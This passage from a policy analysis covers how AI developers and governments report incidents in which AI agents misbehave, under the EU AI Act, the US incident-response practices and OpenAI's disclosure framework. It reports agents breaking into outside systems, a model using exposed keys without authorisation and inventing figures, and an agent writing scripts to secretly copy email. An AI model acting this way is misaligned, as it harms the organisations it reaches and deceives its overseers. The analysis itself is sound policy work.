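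Detection took up more than half of the 97 days between the Medicare breach and its announcement. It took up an even larger share of Anthropic's delay. The earliest break-in that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, but the company notified the organisations it could reach within three days of identifying the cases. A strict deadline for sending warnings would therefore have removed only part of the wait.

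### The EU duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
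- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance sets more specific deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed the whole code. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so they may never start if the developer rarely checks its logs.

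It is less clear whether the duty covers tests before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic's hacking tests fit that definition poorly because they were meant to be simulations and reached real companies by mistake.

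Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Medicare agent also ran on an internal model. On a plain reading, the Act may not have required a report on either incident.

There is a reasonable argument for the opposite reading. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, developers of these models should manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle. In addition, about 5 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, so a developer would struggle to argue that testing it took place before release. The Commission could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing guidance on internal models that escape their test environments.

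Even for a released model, the categories leave out some of the 2026 cases. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the categories cleanly, although OpenAI sent the Commission a report. These reports go to authorities, not the public, so the volunteers who ran the wiki would not have benefited directly.

### The US practices of October 2026

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for AI incident response on 16 October. The document calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order requires that term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

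National Law Review distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem because it takes a significant uninstructed action that breaches the limits of the task or of human oversight. In a cybersecurity incident, as the law defines it, a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server.

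The US definition covers DseWiki much better than the European categories do. OpenAI had allowed its agents only to read, and the agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident. Their other examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical equipment. The definition depends on what the agent did, so an event can qualify before anyone has shown serious harm.

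A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident, although the danger of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. For example, an agent might find a working route out of its sandbox but finish its task without using it.

The agencies ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. In the Hugging Face case, that would include the Modal customer whose application the agents used to launch part of the attack. Operators should also give the affected organisation's responders a timeline and transcripts, which are much more useful than a general statement that a model misbehaved.

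Operators should first meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why, not only on which system it compromised. The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company reluctant to share details could decide that doing so is not appropriate.

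The practices create no legal duty, but lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and expect the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That seems likely, because courts have few other official standards for judging a developer's conduct.

The Mitiga executive who wrote for TechRadar objects that the guidance is written for organisations that train or evaluate agents, while the organisations harmed were doing neither. By the executive's count, about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The objection is partly fair, because the guidance gives a hospital or a software company little advice on what to do when it is warned, but the practice on notifying affected parties is plainly meant to help such organisations.

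### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, eleven days after it confirmed its part in the DseWiki posts. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to make it public. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had often waited to combine several cases or add them to the documentation for a new model.

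Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little more investigation within six business days, and cases that need some technical review within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that these include cases in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, and that OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have been one of them. OpenAI therefore has no deadline for publishing a case that involves a break-in at another organisation, where delay can do the most harm.

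The framework came with six reports. In one, a model looking for a company's earnings figures searched for exposed access keys, used them without authorisation and invented the figures when it still could not find them. In another, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI published that case about 11 months later.

Researchers can learn from these reports what kinds of misbehaviour to look for, but the owner of an exposed key needs a private warning so that it can cancel the key. OpenAI cautioned that the reports do not show how often models misbehave. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* adds that the reports were an initial set, not a full account of known cases, and that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software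 packages.

A report of 18 November shows what the framework can produce. After OpenAI reset an agent's context (the text the model works from), the agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection but was "uncertain", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

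OpenAI could probably have kept the incident private, because nobody outside the company had reported the scripts and no email had left the company. Instead, it published a report a few weeks after the event and acknowledged that the cause was unknown. Other developers can therefore look for the same behaviour without waiting for OpenAI to explain it. But the event was harmless and internal, which made it easy to disclose, so the report is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would disclose another Medicare breach.

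The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that when OpenAI released the framework, it said no industry-wide standard existed for disclosing misalignment. The Next Web had already qualified a similar claim by pointing to the EU code that OpenAI had signed. Both are partly right, because the code covers serious breaches and harm but not a model that hides its mistakes or fills an old wiki.

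### Early warning or checked facts

Early warning lets the affected organisation start repairs before anyone understands the whole event. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability in its portal only on 15 September, according to Information Age, at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the break-in. Evidence can also be lost before a late warning arrives. If an organisation deletes its access logs after 60 days, a warning on day 83 comes too late for it to check what the agent did or whether another intruder used the same vulnerability. The Mitiga executive therefore advises organisations to keep such logs for longer.

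Developers reply that they need time to validate what they find. Suppose an automated search of old test runs flags 200 possible break-ins, of which ten are real. If the developer warns all 200 organisations at once, 190 will investigate for nothing and may ignore the next warning. Even when a break-in is real, the developer may not yet know which data the agent read, and correcting the warning a week later can cause more alarm than the original message.

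Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other organisations' software, when a security engineer discovers a flaw, a second one reviews the report before it goes out. This check is sensible, but it should take days at most. Confirming that an agent ran commands on a particular server mainly requires reading one run's logs, whereas explaining why it did so can take months. The affected organisation needs only the confirmation to start work.

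A developer could send a short warning once someone has confirmed that the incident is real. The warning would give the address of the affected system, the time, the method used and a contact person, and other details could follow. Similarly, the AI Act already allows providers of high-risk systems to submit an incomplete initial report to the authorities and complete it later. Jason Kwon of OpenAI accepted in Sydney that the company should have told affected organisations sooner, even with partial information, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how many days the first check should take.

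Publication can reasonably come later than the private warning, because announcing a vulnerability before its owner has fixed it may attract attackers. The 14 days between OpenAI's email and Australia's announcement are easier to defend than the 29 days before the email, since Services Australia used part of those 14 days to confirm the vulnerability and secure the system.

### Getting the warning to someone who will act on it

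OpenAI's policy is generally to report flaws through the recipient's own procedure, which may explain why it wrote to Services Australia's public inbox. That procedure suits a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. When the developer's own agent has already used the flaw, the developer is also reporting an intrusion and should contact the people who handle intrusions, by telephone if necessary. OpenAI's policy allows this, because the company reserves the right to choose another route.

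Organisations that receive reports can also fail to respond to them. In July 2026, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge reports of flaws, ideally within two or three business days, and to handle them separately from ordinary customer support. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) notes that CISA itself had just admitted to missing a warning. A researcher who found CISA's internal access keys in a public code repository sent nine emails and got no answer, and the agency learned of the problem only when a reporter called.

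By that standard, Services Australia was not especially slow, since its staff found OpenAI's email within 36 hours. A wait of a few days may be acceptable for a theoretical flaw but is too long for a break-in, so a public inbox needs a way to mark reports of intrusions as urgent.

### The US–China channel

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two governments would have a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Axios reported that the United States called the dialogue one on "super intelligence", while China's statement the next day called it an AI dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Messages about incidents would normally be confidential, so outsiders may not learn whether either side has used the channel.

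Its main value would be preventing misunderstandings. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, officials in Beijing might take it for a US intelligence operation. A quick message from Washington, with the developer's records, could help persuade them that it was an accident. Beijing could also use it to notify Washington, since The Indian Express lists the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that have reported misaligned behaviour by their models.

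However, a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare breach, so US officials would have had nothing to tell anyone during that time. The channel also covers only two countries, so it would not have helped Australia or Germany.

### A common format for near misses

Governments and developers have no shared international record of near misses. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards collects cases from news reports, so it leaves out most of what developers find in private tests. In 2025, the OECD proposed a common reporting framework for AI incidents, but its use is voluntary.

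Eurasia Review suggests a short record for each event, covering the agent's assignment and tools, the action that went beyond the assignment, the evidence, how the event was detected and contained, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions for resuming work. The record would also separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent. Readers could then tell at once that the Medicare agent had a research task and the Hugging Face agents had a hacking task, a difference obscured by headlines about "rogue AI".

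A detailed record can help attackers if it reveals a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed, so the proposal combines confidential technical reports with public summaries. If only the largest developers could afford to complete the reports, failures at smaller ones would be missed. A one-page template would reduce the cost, though protecting and searching the underlying logs would still be expensive.

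Participants in NIST's May workshop also recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk reports that NIST now plans to examine what AI incident reports need to contain and to set up a group where interested organisations can share lessons. This work is preparatory, and any format NIST produces would be used internationally only if other governments adopted it.

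### The FTC inquiry, federal bills and state action

On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The inquiry may reveal what the companies knew and when, but it does not by itself create a general duty to warn anyone.

The bills before Congress to create a national investigations board also mainly concern what happens after an incident. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the federal government, though the reporting would still be voluntary.

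California's 2025 law on advanced AI models requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. But the definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposed files but hurt nobody may not qualify.

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under a different law, on unfair competition. He called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about its agents' intrusions and that most of these cases never became public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. If the allegation about notifications is right, private warnings have been much more common than public disclosures,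 and public lists of incidents understate the total.

### When the affected organisation is abroad

If the EU code's five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office in Brussels by 17 August. It could still have waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, because neither the AI Act nor California's incident-reporting rule requires the developer to warn the owner of the system. An authority that receives a report may pass it on to another country, but the affected organisation cannot count on that.

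Contracts do not fill this gap, because an agent on the open web can reach organisations that have no agreement with its developer. The stronger terms on incident notification that NIST's workshop participants recommended could help a company that buys an AI service, but Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer in this case, and neither were the volunteers at DseWiki.

The affected country can pass its own reporting law, as Australia plans to do. This should work fairly well against a large company that wants to do business there, but less well against a small developer with no staff, assets or customers in the country. Developers would also face a different reporting deadline and definition of an incident in each country, and organisations in countries without such a law would still depend on developers choosing to inform them.

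The developer's home country is in a better position to close the gap, because it can enforce a penalty. It could require developers to warn the owner of any outside system that their agents enter, in any country, and to send a copy to that country's national cyber agency. The US practices already recommend warning affected parties and do not limit this to American ones. If a law had made that recommendation binding, set a short deadline and covered models still in training, Services Australia would have had a right to the warning in August.
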